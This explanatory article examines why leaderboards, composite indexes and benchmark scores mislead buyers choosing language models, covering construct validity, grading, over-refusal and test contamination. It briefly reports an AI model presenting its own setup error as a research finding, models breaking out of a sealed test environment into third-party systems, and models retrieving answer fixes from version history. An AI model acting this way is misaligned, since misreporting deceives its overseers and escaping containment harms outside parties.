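# Why public leaderboards and benchmark scores are not enough to choose a language model for deployment

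## How public scores are made and how buyers use them

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to answer questions, write code and carry out tasks in other software. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to their models over the internet, and some developers publish the model itself (its "weights") for anyone to run. An organisation that wants to build on one of these models has dozens to choose from and seldom has time to try them all, so public test results are a natural place to start.

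A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. In *More than Marketing?*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024) use a definition that also requires a community of researchers to have adopted the test as a shared way of comparing methods. That requirement matters to buyers too, because they have nothing to compare a score against if nobody else reports results on the test.

To test a model on a benchmark, somebody has to write the prompt, decide which tools the model may use, set limits on its output, and build the software that feeds in the tasks and collects the answers. Together these make up the test harness. A leaderboard is a public table that ranks models by benchmark score or by users' votes. An endpoint is a hosted service through which customers call a model, with its own hardware, settings and price. Several companies may sell the same open model, each at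 its own endpoint.

### Three kinds of public ranking

The simplest kind of leaderboard runs every model on the same fixed questions. *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (Sayed and Schuldt, 2025) describes an early one, the Open LLM Leaderboard, which took submissions from the public and gave every model the questions in the same order. HELM, a family of leaderboards from Stanford University, also uses fixed tests, but Stanford staff choose which models to run.

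Other leaderboards have no answer key. On LMArena, a visitor types any prompt, two unnamed models reply, and the visitor votes for the better reply. The site names the models only after the vote. A rating system like the one used for chess players turns the votes into a ranking.

Composite indexes, the third kind, combine many benchmarks into one number. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models and publishes the results, launched version 5 of its Intelligence Index on 27 October 2026. The index is a weighted average of nine tests in four equally weighted categories: knowledge work, coding, science and "general".

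| Test | What the model has to do | Weight | Leader at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | Produce files for long business projects | 15% | Claude Sonnet 5.5 (rating 1812) |
| AutomationBench-AA | Run workflows across simulated business apps | 5% | Gemini 4 Argon (78%) |
| GDP.pdf | Answer from long professional documents | 5% | Muse Wonder Full (33%) |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Change open-source code well enough for a maintainer to accept | 15% | Claude Opus 5.5 (46%) |
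| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Complete tasks on a command line | 10% | Kimi K3.1 Pro (67%) |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | Carry out research workflows on a command line | 15% | GPT-6 Astra (63%) |
| CritPt v2, hard subset | Solve research-level physics problems | 10% | GPT-6 Astra (72%) |
| AA-Omniscience | Recall facts without inventing any | 15% | Claude Opus 5.5 (48) |
| HLE-Diamond | Answer expert-level questions | 10% | Claude Opus 5.5 (68%) |

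Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest overall score, 58, one point ahead of GPT-6 Astra, but six different models led at least one of the nine tests. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46 overall, twelve points behind the leader, and still had the best result on Terminal-Bench 4.0. A team that wanted a model for that kind of work and sorted by the overall index would have overlooked it. GDP.pdf counts for only 5% of the index, so a 20-point gain on it raises the index by one point. That makes the index of little use to a firm whose business is reading long contracts. The standings also depend on which tests are included. The best open-weights model trailed the leader by 3 points in version 4.3 of the index and by 12 in version 5.

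The research institute Epoch AI built its Capabilities Index for a different difficulty. Models from different years have often taken different tests, because people stop using the old tests once they become too easy. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the index links 41 benchmarks through the models that have taken more than one of them. (Google DeepMind, whose models are among those ranked, funded the paper behind the method; Epoch describes the index as its own independent product.) The statistics come from educational testing, where examiners have long had to compare pupils who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives each model a capability *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*, and fits all of them at once to the known scores with this formula:

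expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The benchmark's slope measures how fast the score rises with capability around that point. Epoch gives the example of two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes, 0.21 for ARC-AGI and 0.08 for WeirdML. When a model's capability rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI but only from 39% to 59% on WeirdML. The same ten-point rise in the index therefore adds 47 percentage points on one test and 20 on the other, and no general rule converts index points into success at a given job. The scale also has no natural zero. Epoch sets an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, then scores everything else relative to those two, with a 90% credible interval around each estimate.

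Epoch also publishes separate indexes for mathematics and software engineering, which can rank models differently from its overall index. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra ranked first overall with 166, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 with 164. On software engineering, Claude Fable 5.1 scored higher, 167 to 164.

### One task from start to finish

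All of these indexes are built from individual tasks that somebody had to write and grade. For example, SWE-bench, for years the best-known coding benchmark, takes its tasks from GitHub, where programmers keep shared code and report faults in it. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes the procedure in detail.

SWE-bench builds a task from an ordinary bug fix, using the user's report, the code before the repair, and a test written by people who already knew the answer. For example, a user of SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics, reported that the function kernS crashed on the expression (2\*x)/(x-1) because it used a variable before giving it a value. Someone then submitted a change with the repair and a new test, which checks that kernS returns the right formula for that expression.

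The model under test gets the text of the complaint and access to the code, but not the tests. It can explore the code and edit files, then submits its edits as a patch. The grading software runs two groups of tests on the patched code. The FAIL_TO_PASS tests failed before the human repair and passed after it, so they check whether the fault is gone. The PASS_TO_PASS tests passed both before and after, so they check that the patch has not broken anything else. The model has to pass both groups, so a patch that fixes kernS but breaks a neighbouring function gets no credit.

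The published score is the share of tasks that end in a pass. SWE-bench Verified has 500 of them, which OpenAI selected after 93 software developers had screened 1,699 tasks from the original set. When OpenAI reported 33.2% for its GPT-4o model in August 2024, that meant 166 tasks out of 500. (OpenAI dropped the benchmark as a measure of the strongest models in February 2026, over faulty tests and leaked tasks.)

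### Choices that the number hides

The 33.2% figure doesn't show how the model worked on the tasks, which can affect the score more than the choice of model does. OpenAI gives an example from SWE-bench Lite, a smaller and easier selection of the tasks. GPT-4 solved 2.7% of them with an early harness that simply retrieved pieces of code and showed them to the model, and 28.3% with a later harness, CodeR.

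Reasoning effort has a similar effect. Many current models let the customer choose how much the model works through a problem before it answers. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 58 on the Artificial Analysis index at its maximum setting. At its low setting, which costs about a tenth as much per task, it scores 35, one point below Anthropic's small model, Claude Haiku 5.5, at maximum effort. A company that chooses Opus 5.5 because it leads the index, then deploys it at low effort to save money, is using a system that ranks much lower.

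Benchmark designers also choose how to score answers. AutomationBench-AA gives partial credit for each objective a model completes, but gives zero for the whole task if the model breaks a guardrail. GDP.pdf has 1,275 criteria over 100 tasks, about 13 per task, and an answer counts only if it meets every criterion for its task. The leading model on GDP.pdf, which scores 33%, could therefore still give mostly right answers on most tasks, and a model that scores 78% on AutomationBench-AA has not necessarily finished 78% of its tasks.

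Scores also depend on how many attempts a model gets and how the tester counts them. Artificial Analysis runs each HLE-Diamond question once and each CritPt problem five times, and averages over the attempts, so a problem that a model solves three times in five counts as 0.6. A different tester could count it as solved if any of the five attempts worked. Artificial Analysis publishes these rules, along with its prompts, its output limits and its caps on the number of steps (500 for a business project in AA-Briefcase, 50 for a workflow in AutomationBench-AA). In AA-Briefcase the model has no internet connection and nobody to ask for clarification, which is a sensible way to treat models alike but differs from working conditions in most offices.

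### The score's question and the buyer's

A benchmark score measures how often a system passed a particular set of tasks. A buyer needs to know which option will do their own work acceptably and within their limits. The tested system is a model plus somebody else's harness, while the buyer will use an endpoint plus whatever they build around it. The benchmark's tasks also differ from the buyer's work, and a pass rate doesn't settle what counts as acceptable, so the buyer has to set that standard. The score mostly leaves out the buyer's limits on money, delay, and where data may go.

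Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real work tasks from inside Epoch. None met the standard that Epoch applies to its employees, including the two models at the top of Epoch's own index. First place on the index therefore did not settle whether a model's work was good enough for Epoch. The tasks and the standard came from one small organisation, and another employer might have been satisfied.

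A good deal can go wrong between the score and the purchase:

- the benchmark tasks may differ from the buyer's
- questions may have leaked, or the grading may be faulty
- the gap between two models may be smaller than the noise
- the people who vote may want other things than the buyer's users do
- results may not hold on new tasks or on a second run
- the best model may be too slow or too expensive
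- the hosted service may not behave like the model in the test
- privacy or security may rule an option out
- rare errors may do serious harm

### How buyers use scores

Vendors expect buyers to look at benchmark scores. Ganhotra (2026) writes in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that by the time OpenAI retired SWE-bench Verified, its scores appeared regularly in launch announcements, sales presentations and companies' adoption plans. The essay gives the hypothetical example of an engineering director who sees "70%" in a vendor's slides and reorganises a team around the model, but the evidence on real buyers suggests they are more cautious.

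Hardy and colleagues interviewed 19 people in the United States in September 2024, of whom eight worked in product, eight in research and three in policy. All of them used benchmarks to compare models. For the researchers, a higher score was often enough, because that is how papers get published. People in product and policy wanted to know whether a model was good enough in absolute terms, and they mostly felt that benchmarks could not show this. One software developer had never seen anyone base a launch decision on a benchmark. Another participant, who worked on safety features, got nervous when colleagues proposed doing so.

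The most useful finding is that a poor score was more likely to disqualify a model than a good score was to qualify it. One research engineer called a really bad result a "hammer blow" that could end a project. After a good result, the product teams still built internal tests, inspected outputs by hand or brought in trial users. With only nineteen participants, some recruited through others, the study cannot establish how common these practices are, but they make sense and are consistent with larger surveys.

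The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which has a financial interest in the market as an investor in OpenAI, has repeatedly polled technology executives at large companies. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in the firm's report *How 100 Enterprise CIOs Are Building and Buying Gen AI in 2025*, write that buyers increasingly use outside rankings such as LMArena as an "initial filter", and then turn to internal benchmarks, trials and feedback from employees. "You still need to assess yourself," one executive told them. Security and cost had become more important relative to accuracy when choosing a model. Another executive said price counted for more because every model was by then good enough for most tasks.

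The firm's next survey, *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026), found that 81% of the companies were testing or using models from at least three families. The share had been 68% less than twelve months earlier. OpenAI led in general chatbots and customer support, and Anthropic led in software development and data analysis. The respondents were 100 executives from a survey vendor's database, not a random sample, and the firm warns that they may over-represent companies that are further along with AI. The firm is also an OpenAI investor, so its figures on OpenAI's market share call for some care. The spread across several suppliers is easier to believe because it does not obviously favor any one of them, and it suggests that buyers do not simply choose whichever model ranks first.

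Even critics of leaderboards grant them some use. *Stop chasing AI benchmarks* (Candelon, Evgeniou and colleagues, 2025) is a commentary by writers from consulting, private equity and a business school. It argues that popular tests of school mathematics and graduate-level science are little help in judging a customer-service chatbot, and that companies should test models on their own queries and documents. But it accepts that public benchmarks give a rough sense of direction, and that coding benchmarks are useful to companies buying a model for writing code.

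Public scores also spare buyers a lot of testing. The nine tests in the Artificial Analysis index add up to roughly 6,250 attempts for every model, under one set of rules, and few buyers could repeat that for twenty candidates. Artificial Analysis calls its index more useful than any other single metric but says it "may not apply directly to every use case". A buyer can accept that caveat without judging the claim that the index is the most useful. It is sensible to use the scores as Hardy and colleagues' participants did, to cut a long list down to a short one and drop models that do badly on something the job plainly needs. The individual tests are a better guide for this than the composite, as Kimi's place on Terminal-Bench shows.

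## What benchmark tasks measure and what they leave out

A buyer who looks past the composite index to individual tests has to trust the labels on those tests. A "reasoning" or "safety" score is useful only if the tasks require the kind of reasoning or safe behaviour the buyer needs. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability its designers say it measures.

The idea of construct validity comes from psychology, where researchers can't observe a personality trait directly and have to infer it from answers to a questionnaire. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, points out that users care about whether a model can do mathematics rather than how it does on any particular mathematics benchmark, because that ability decides whether it can prepare their taxes or price their insurance.

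### How to check what a test measures

One check is whether a benchmark's tasks cover the ability it is meant to measure, which psychologists call content validity. The designers of GSM8K, a well-known set of grade-school word problems, wanted to measure "multi-step mathematical reasoning" and did so by comparing each final answer with a key. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, consider it a generally valid test of grade-school mathematics. They are more cautious about treating the score as evidence of general logical reasoning, partly because the problems also require reading comprehension and arithmetic.

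Benchmarks that reuse exam questions may not test arithmetic with awkward numbers. Examiners who forbid calculators choose numbers that work out neatly. A model could therefore do well on AIME, an American mathematics competition that bans calculators, without being tested on the kind of figures found in a company's accounts.

Two more checks compare tests with each other. The first, which researchers call convergence, is whether tests of the same ability rank models in a similar order. If two bias tests rank the same models very differently, either one of them measures something else or "bias" covers more than one thing. The second, called discrimination (in the sense of telling things apart), is whether tests of different abilities rank models less similarly. If a bias test ranks models just as a logic test does, a buyer who already has the logic score learns little from the bias score.

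### How researchers build benchmarks

Bean and colleagues also reviewed how often benchmark designers take this kind of care. They started with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189, and a language model screened those down to 522. Then 29 specialists checked the 522 by hand and kept 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. For each paper, a reviewer answered a fixed set of questions about the ability being tested, the tasks, the scoring and the designers' conclusions.

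| What the benchmark's paper contained | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| A definition of the ability | 78% |
| Evidence that the test measures the ability | 53% |
| A comparison with other benchmarks of similar abilities | 35% |
| Human results on the same tasks | 32% |
| Uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16% |
| Complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

Even where the designers gave a definition, about half the time it was for something that specialists define in different ways, such as "harmlessness". Two benchmarks of harmlessness may therefore test quite different behaviour. Many designers also used whatever tasks were easiest to get, which statisticians call convenience sampling. About 12% of the benchmarks relied on it entirely. (The paper is inconsistent about how many used it at least in part: the total is 27% in one place and works out at 39% in another.)

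According to the paper's appendix, only 23 benchmarks came with a comparison between test results and performance in a more realistic setting, such as a medical exam score compared with the model's usefulness to working doctors. The reviewers classed another 119 as realistic in themselves. For most of the rest, nobody had checked whether models that scored well also performed well in practice.

These percentages are approximate. Two reviewers independently coded a sample of 46 papers, and their agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper, and everything after 2024. But outside reviewers still run into poor documentation. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch AI had recently examined eight benchmarks. It graded one as "Verified" and three as "Flawed", and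 lacked the information to judge the other four.

### Whether tests with the same label agree

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, checked convergence and discrimination by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks. They labelled each benchmark with the ability it was meant to test, based mostly on its designers' description. The labels for the 17 capability benchmarks were reasoning, knowledge, comprehension and summarisation. The labels for the 39 safety benchmarks were bias, ethics, privacy, refusal, over-refusal, safety detection and unsafe behaviour.

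The team dropped eight benchmarks before the main analysis. On four of these, the best model was barely ahead of the middle one. On the other four, scores depended too much on how models formatted their answers. For example, the team's prompt for bAbI asked for a single word, but 52 of the 1,000 questions needed a two-word route such as "west north", and 47 models got all 52 wrong.

The team then ranked the models on each of the remaining 48 benchmarks and calculated a rank correlation for every pair. A correlation of 1 means the models rank in the same order on both benchmarks, 0 means the two orders are unrelated, and -1 means one order is the reverse of the other. If the labels are sound, two benchmarks with the same label should have a higher correlation than two with different labels.

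Rankings lose detail, so the team also analysed individual answers on the 37 benchmarks where each answer was either right or wrong. They used the formula behind Epoch's index without its slope, so the chance of a correct answer depends only on the gap between the model's ability and the question's difficulty. For each pair of benchmarks, they fitted the formula twice, once giving each model a single ability and once giving it a separate ability for each benchmark. They held back a fifth of the answers and compared how well the two versions predicted them, using AUC, the probability that the formula gives a randomly chosen correct answer a higher chance of being correct than a randomly chosen wrong one. If separate abilities hardly improve the predictions, the two benchmarks are probably measuring much the same thing.

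Safety tests with the same label often gave conflicting results. For refusal, safety detection and bias, many pairs had correlations near or below zero. Across all safety labels, the average correlation between tests with the same label was 0.29 lower than for capability tests. The pattern was similar for individual answers, where modeling separate abilities raised the AUC by 0.032 for safety tests with the same label, compared with 0.012 for capability tests.

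Desai and colleagues don't take this to mean that the safety tests are badly made. "Bias" may cover several different things, and what counts as safe depends on the task and the user. Whatever the reason, a buyer can't assume that a model with a high score on one refusal test will do well on another. A vendor who calls a model "safe" should be able to name the test, and the buyer should look at the requests in it.

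Refusal tests measure whether a model turns down harmful requests, while over-refusal tests measure whether it answers harmless ones. The average correlation between them was -0.42, so models that did better on one tended to do worse on the other. A pharmacy choosing a chatbot needs to look at both scores, because a model with a high refusal score might refuse to tell customers the maximum dose of a painkiller.

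Among capability tests other than summarisation, those with the same label agreed no more closely than those with different labels. A single ability predicted the answers to a reasoning test and a knowledge test about as well as it predicted the answers to two reasoning tests (assuming a separate ability for each test improved the predictions by 0.011 and 0.016 respectively). A buyer who sees that a model leads on both "reasoning" and "knowledge" has therefore learned little more than that the model is strong overall.

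Part of this agreement probably comes from the wide range of model sizes. The open models had 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and across that range the large models will beat the small ones at almost everything. Kearns found a similar problem in scores from the Open LLM Leaderboard, where the "capabilities" that standard statistical methods extracted largely reflected model size. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not correct for general ability.

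The models on a buyer's shortlist usually span a much narrower range, and differences between abilities can show up among them. Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on Epoch's mathematics index while trailing Claude Fable 5.1 on software engineering. A specific label such as "software engineering" may therefore help separate strong models even if "reasoning" and "knowledge" do not.

BBQ is the best-known test of social bias, but its accuracy score tracked how well models reason. The test uses questions about short passages. In one example, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to choose who is strong. The passage doesn't give enough information to tell, so the correct choice is "not answerable". A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons badly, and the accuracy score counts both as the same mistake.

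Across the 53 models, BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with reasoning tests than with other bias tests, by 0.15 on average (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). AI companies rely on this score. In the recent model releases that Desai and colleagues reviewed, BBQ accuracy was the only bias benchmark for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and one of two for Claude Opus 4.6. An employer choosing a model to sort job applications could easily read high BBQ accuracy as evidence of fairness, when it may mostly show that the model reads carefully. BBQ's separate bias score is worth asking for, but a more direct check would be to give the model pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name.

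In the bias tests, a benchmark's gender score agreed much more closely with its own race score than with another benchmark's gender score. The design of the test seemed to affect the scores more than the group it was about.

The scoring method also strongly influenced whether benchmarks agreed. Benchmarks that use another language model to judge answers tended to agree with each other whether or not they shared a label. When Desai and colleagues separated these from the other benchmarks, a shared scoring method, but not a shared label, predicted agreement. Two wins on tests with the same kind of grader therefore provide less independent evidence than a buyer might assume.

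Most of the 53 models are old by late 2026 standards, so the study's results might not apply to newer ones. To check, the team repeated the analysis separately for models released before October 2024 and for later ones. Eight of the nine main results held in both groups, and several were stronger among the newer models. The ninth was in the same direction in both groups but was no longer statistically clear with half as many models.

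### Whether a passing answer is good enough to use

A test can measure the right ability and still be easier than the job. Epoch AI has called the setup of SWE-bench Verified realistic, since the model starts from the same bug report and code as a maintainer would. (Maintainers are the programmers who look after a project and decide which changes to accept.)

In an analysis of coding benchmarks, OpenAI notes that open-source bug reports and repairs often come out of long exchanges between maintainers and contributors. When a benchmark designer turns them into isolated tasks, the description, the code and the tests don't always fit together. The human repairs are also short, averaging about 17 changed lines of code in a sample of 95 tasks from SWE-bench Verified.

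METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) compares SWE-bench's automatic grading with the judgement of project maintainers. A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code, and merging it into main means accepting it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, hired four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects to review 296 patches by five models. The maintainers decided whether they would accept each patch or ask for changes. METR did not tell them whether a person or a model had written it.

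Maintainers don't always agree, so METR also gave them 47 of the original human repairs. The projects had already accepted all of these, but this time the maintainers accepted only 68%. METR treated that figure as the ceiling and divided the models' results by it, so a model with a raw acceptance rate of 34% gets an adjusted score of 50%.

Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half the patches that passed the automatic tests. The models' scores were on average 24 percentage points lower under the maintainers than under the automatic grader, or 35 points lower without the adjustment. Some rejections were about style or the project's coding standards, but others were more serious because the patch did not fix the fault or broke other code.

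In the review, METR also found GPT-5 substantially weaker than the Anthropic models on code quality, although similar numbers of patches from each model had passed the automatic tests: 60 from Claude Opus 4, 61 from GPT-5 and 63 from Claude Sonnet 4.5. The difference in quality would matter to a company whose programmers will have to maintain the code for years.

METR cautions that the models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor would normally revise the work after a review, and that better prompting might fix many of the faults. The maintainers also worked without their usual automatic checks, but METR asked them to overlook missing tests, which favored the models. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the size of the gap may have changed. FrontierCode 2.0, one of the tests in the Artificial Analysis index, now uses acceptance by a maintainer as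 its standard.

### Whether a good score means work is ready to hand over

Epoch AI gave six models 11 office tasks based on what its own staff do, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. It graded the results against the requirements a human employee would have to meet (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of these requirements on average.

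Epoch would have rejected every output or sent it back for revision, and somebody would have had to find the mistakes first, so the 65% figure doesn't mean that the models could take over 65% of the work. The requirements the models met may also have been the easier ones. For example, the models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into practical experiments.

In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on output length too low for the models it was testing, and 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities, and a reader who saw only the finished report could easily have believed it. In another task, Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart despite having plenty of examples of Epoch's graphic style. The models generally did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data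 analysis, than on work that called for judgement.

Epoch also found that Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable basic chart on the first attempt, so Epoch removed that task from the test and now partly automates it. A buyer who relied on the 65% average would have missed this, because the average doesn't show whether the model does a particular task well enough to automate it.

Vendors describe the same models much more confidently. GPT-6.2 Astra was among the six models that fell short of Epoch's standard in Hong's November test, but OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* has a section headed "Professional outputs that match industry standards". OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits that model with handling "the most demanding professional work with unmatched speed, accuracy, and judgment".

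These statements don't necessarily contradict each other, because a model can be better than every other model and still fall short of a competent employee. OpenAI may also have been referring to different work or using a different standard. A buyer who sees "professional work" in an announcement needs to find out which profession and tasks it refers to, and who judged the results.

### Benchmarks built from professional work

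Defenders can fairly answer the complaint that benchmarks look like school exams by pointing to newer ones that are much closer to real jobs. Agents' Last Exam and OpenAI's GDPval both try to cover a wide range of professional work. A law firm will learn more from a model's score on legal documents than from its score on logic puzzles.

Designers still have to decide which jobs to include. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) criticise GDPval and Agents' Last Exam for choosing fields by their share of GDP or from O*NET, the US government's classification of occupations. Their benchmark, GDPx, concentrates on the fields where they expect the strongest models to matter most. Its 206 tasks, made with 14 specialised data partners, cover eleven fields, including chip design, law, finance and biology.

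GDPx is a reasonable way to follow progress in AI, but it doesn't suit every buyer. It excludes government and real estate by design, so a property company would get little from it. It averages only 19 tasks per field, so its results for any one field rest on a small sample. The overall winner may also be the wrong choice for a particular job. GPT-6.2 Astra came first on GDPx, but Kan and colleagues call it bad at software engineering.

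Benchmarks with realistic tasks can also have unrealistic working conditions. The model usually gets its instructions and files at the start and then works alone, as in AA-Briefcase. An employee can ask a colleague what the client wanted, and may have to change plans partway through the work. METR suspects that its findings on code also apply to a version of GDPval and similar benchmarks when people use the scores to predict how much a model will help in human workflows.

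Some benchmark designers have also begun to test models under working conditions. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) reports on a benchmark that puts models through simulated nine-hour workdays. The models' responsibilities change during the day, and they have to follow the organisation's rules without constant direction. Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the workdays and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, while 13 of the 18 models stayed below 20%.

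A company that wants an agent to work unsupervised could use these results to rule out most models. They are less useful for the final choice, because the company's rules and duties will differ from the simulated ones. To make that choice, the company could copy Epoch's method on a small scale. It could give two or three models some tasks that its staff finished last month, then ask the people who normally approve such work to judge each output without knowing which model produced it.

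## Leaked test questions and faulty grading

Another advantage of testing models on tasks that a company's staff finished last month is that the models have almost certainly never seen them. Most well-known public benchmarks are on the internet, and developers train models on text from the internet. Contamination is a model's exposure to test questions or answers before or during the test. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) compares two students who get the same 92% in an exam, one by working out the answers and the other by reading the answer key beforehand.

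Benchmarks can also grade answers wrongly, and the effect is worst when a model has already seen the answers that the faulty grader expects.

### How answers reach a model

The most obvious way for test questions to leak is for copies of them to end up in the training data. Developers try to filter these copies out, but they miss some. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the training data of Olmo 3, one of the few models whose developers publish that data. They found at least 49.5% of the test questions from ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles on which the Olmo team had reported results. The team has since fixed the error. Most companies keep their training data secret, so outsiders can't run the same search on their models.

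Training data can also contain the same task in other words. For example, one exercise in MBPP, a benchmark of short Python problems, asks for a function that flattens a nested list. The Olmo data contained a different function, with a different description, that does the same job. Spiesberger and colleagues found at least one such match for every MBPP problem, and for 76% of the problems they took from CodeForces, a programming contest site. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) points out that solution fragments, forum threads and text generated by other models can also lead a model to the answer, even after a developer has deleted the original question.

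A model may also have been trained on tasks so similar to the test that it learns the pattern. To measure this effect, Spiesberger and colleagues split MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, in half and trained Olmo 3 on variants of the questions in one half. Its accuracy rose from 66% to between 86% and 88%, and rose just as much on the half whose questions had no variants in the training set. The model did not improve on a related reasoning benchmark, but this result is weak evidence because it scored 28% there, and random guessing would get about 24%.

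A real training set contains far fewer variants, so the team repeated the experiment with four variants of each question per 10,000 training examples, their estimate of the natural rate. Three models still scored 10 to 11 points higher on the untouched half than after training without variants. The effect depends on the benchmark, and variants of ZebraLogic puzzles hardly helped. Variants of MBPP problems also raised the score on a different coding test from 55% to 67%, which looks more like real learning. Practice on similar tasks is therefore a problem for a buyer mainly when the gains don't extend to tasks outside the benchmark.

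A model that can use tools can also look up the answer during the test. A coding benchmark usually gives the model a project as it was just before a bug was fixed, but the project's version history may still contain the fix. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), describes this problem in SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified from the data company Scale AI. Without safeguards, models could find the human fix in the history or download the repaired code from GitHub. CAIS hid the history and blocked GitHub, but warned that stronger models might find other ways to get the fixes. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes similar precautions, giving models no network access and no history from after the original bug report.

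Angulo and colleagues note that this kind of contamination is specific to a single run of a test. Two testers can give the same model the same questions and get one clean score and one contaminated score, so the benchmark's designer cannot vouch for either. Isolating the model during a test can also fail. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing on a hacking benchmark broke out of their sealed environment and into third-party systems. OpenAI had deliberately relaxed their safety settings for the test, and accounts differ on whether the models reached an answer key.

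### How testers look for contamination

The standard way to check training data for leaked test questions is to search for long runs of identical text, such as 13 words in a row, and remove whatever matches. Only someone who has the training data can do this, and it misses paraphrases. Spiesberger and colleagues ran several published filters over the matches they had found in the Olmo data. No single filter removed more than 6.5% of them. All the filters together removed 11% of the CodeForces matches and under 1% of the MBPP matches.

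Outsiders can instead use a recall probe, giving the model part of a test item and asking for the rest. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this for SWE-bench Verified in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*. They showed a model each bug report a piece at a time, gave it no access to the code, and had human experts check its replies for details it had not yet been given. Every model showed signs of leakage on more than 65% of the tasks and recalled part of the actual repair or its tests on more than 18%. The 18% figure is stronger evidence of leakage, since a model may know which file handles passwords in a popular project without having seen the task.

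Some tests for contamination make it look more certain than it is. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports an experiment on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in school and university subjects, in which six models had to guess hidden parts of the questions, including answer options. The experiment flagged 72.5% of the sampled questions on average. But much of this came from partial matches, and a model that knows chemistry can often guess a plausible missing option in a chemistry question without having seen the question before.

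A negative result proves even less. *KMMMU* (2026), which introduces a benchmark built from Korean exams, describes giving three models the first 35% of a question and asking them to continue it. They mostly didn't try. This could mean that the questions hadn't leaked, or that the models knew them and declined to recite them.

Tests of verbatim recall may also miss a text that appeared only once in a model's training data. In *Uncovering the Tells*, Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues (2026) propose a more sensitive probe. They have a model predict the next word of a passage twice, once from only the passage so far and once with similar passages placed before it. The extra passages improve predictions on unfamiliar text but tend to worsen them on text the model has memorised. They tested the probe on 11 open models with known training data, comparing a dataset that a model had trained on with one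 that it had not. The probe gave the trained-on dataset the higher contamination score about 95% of the time, compared with 73% for a test of verbatim recall. The researchers describe their results on commercial models as mainly exploratory.

Testers can look for signs of copying in the answers themselves. *SWE Atlas* (2026) compares successful solutions with the human reference code and finds them too different to have been copied word for word. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) treats repetition as a sign of memorisation, on the theory that a model will reproduce a memorised answer in every fresh session. However, some bugs have only one obvious fix, and a model that reasons well would repeat that too.

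A third approach is to compare a model's scores on items from before and after its training cutoff, the date when its training data ends. The model can't have trained on the newer items, so a much lower score on them suggests that it had seen the older ones. But the newer items may also be harder. In Chen and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.4-mini solved 46.8% of SWE-bench Verified but only 17.3% of 110 tasks that programmers had created after its release. It isn't known how much of that gap comes from contamination.

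Chen and colleagues got around this by keeping the tasks and disguising the code. Their software renames a project's files and functions, so that QuerySet might become LedgerSuite, then reorders some parts of the code and rewrites others. The fault and the tests used to check a repair stay the same.

| Model | Solved, original code | Solved, disguised code | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | -6.0 |
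| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | -11.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | -8.4 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite (300 tasks with the clearest leakage) | 56.7% | 42.3% | -14.4 |

Disguising the 110 newer tasks made no difference to GPT-5.4-mini's score, which suggests that the disguise doesn't in itself make tasks harder. But the check is small, because the model solved only 19 of those tasks, and a drop in the same proportion would have meant solving four or five fewer.

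DeepSeek's 26-point lead over GPT-5.4-mini grew to 31 points when the questions were disguised. GPT-5.4-mini's two-point lead over GPT-5.1 disappeared, but the gaps between those two models before and after are both small enough to be chance. Contamination therefore gives a buyer good reason to ignore narrow leads on old public tests, but less reason to ignore wide ones.

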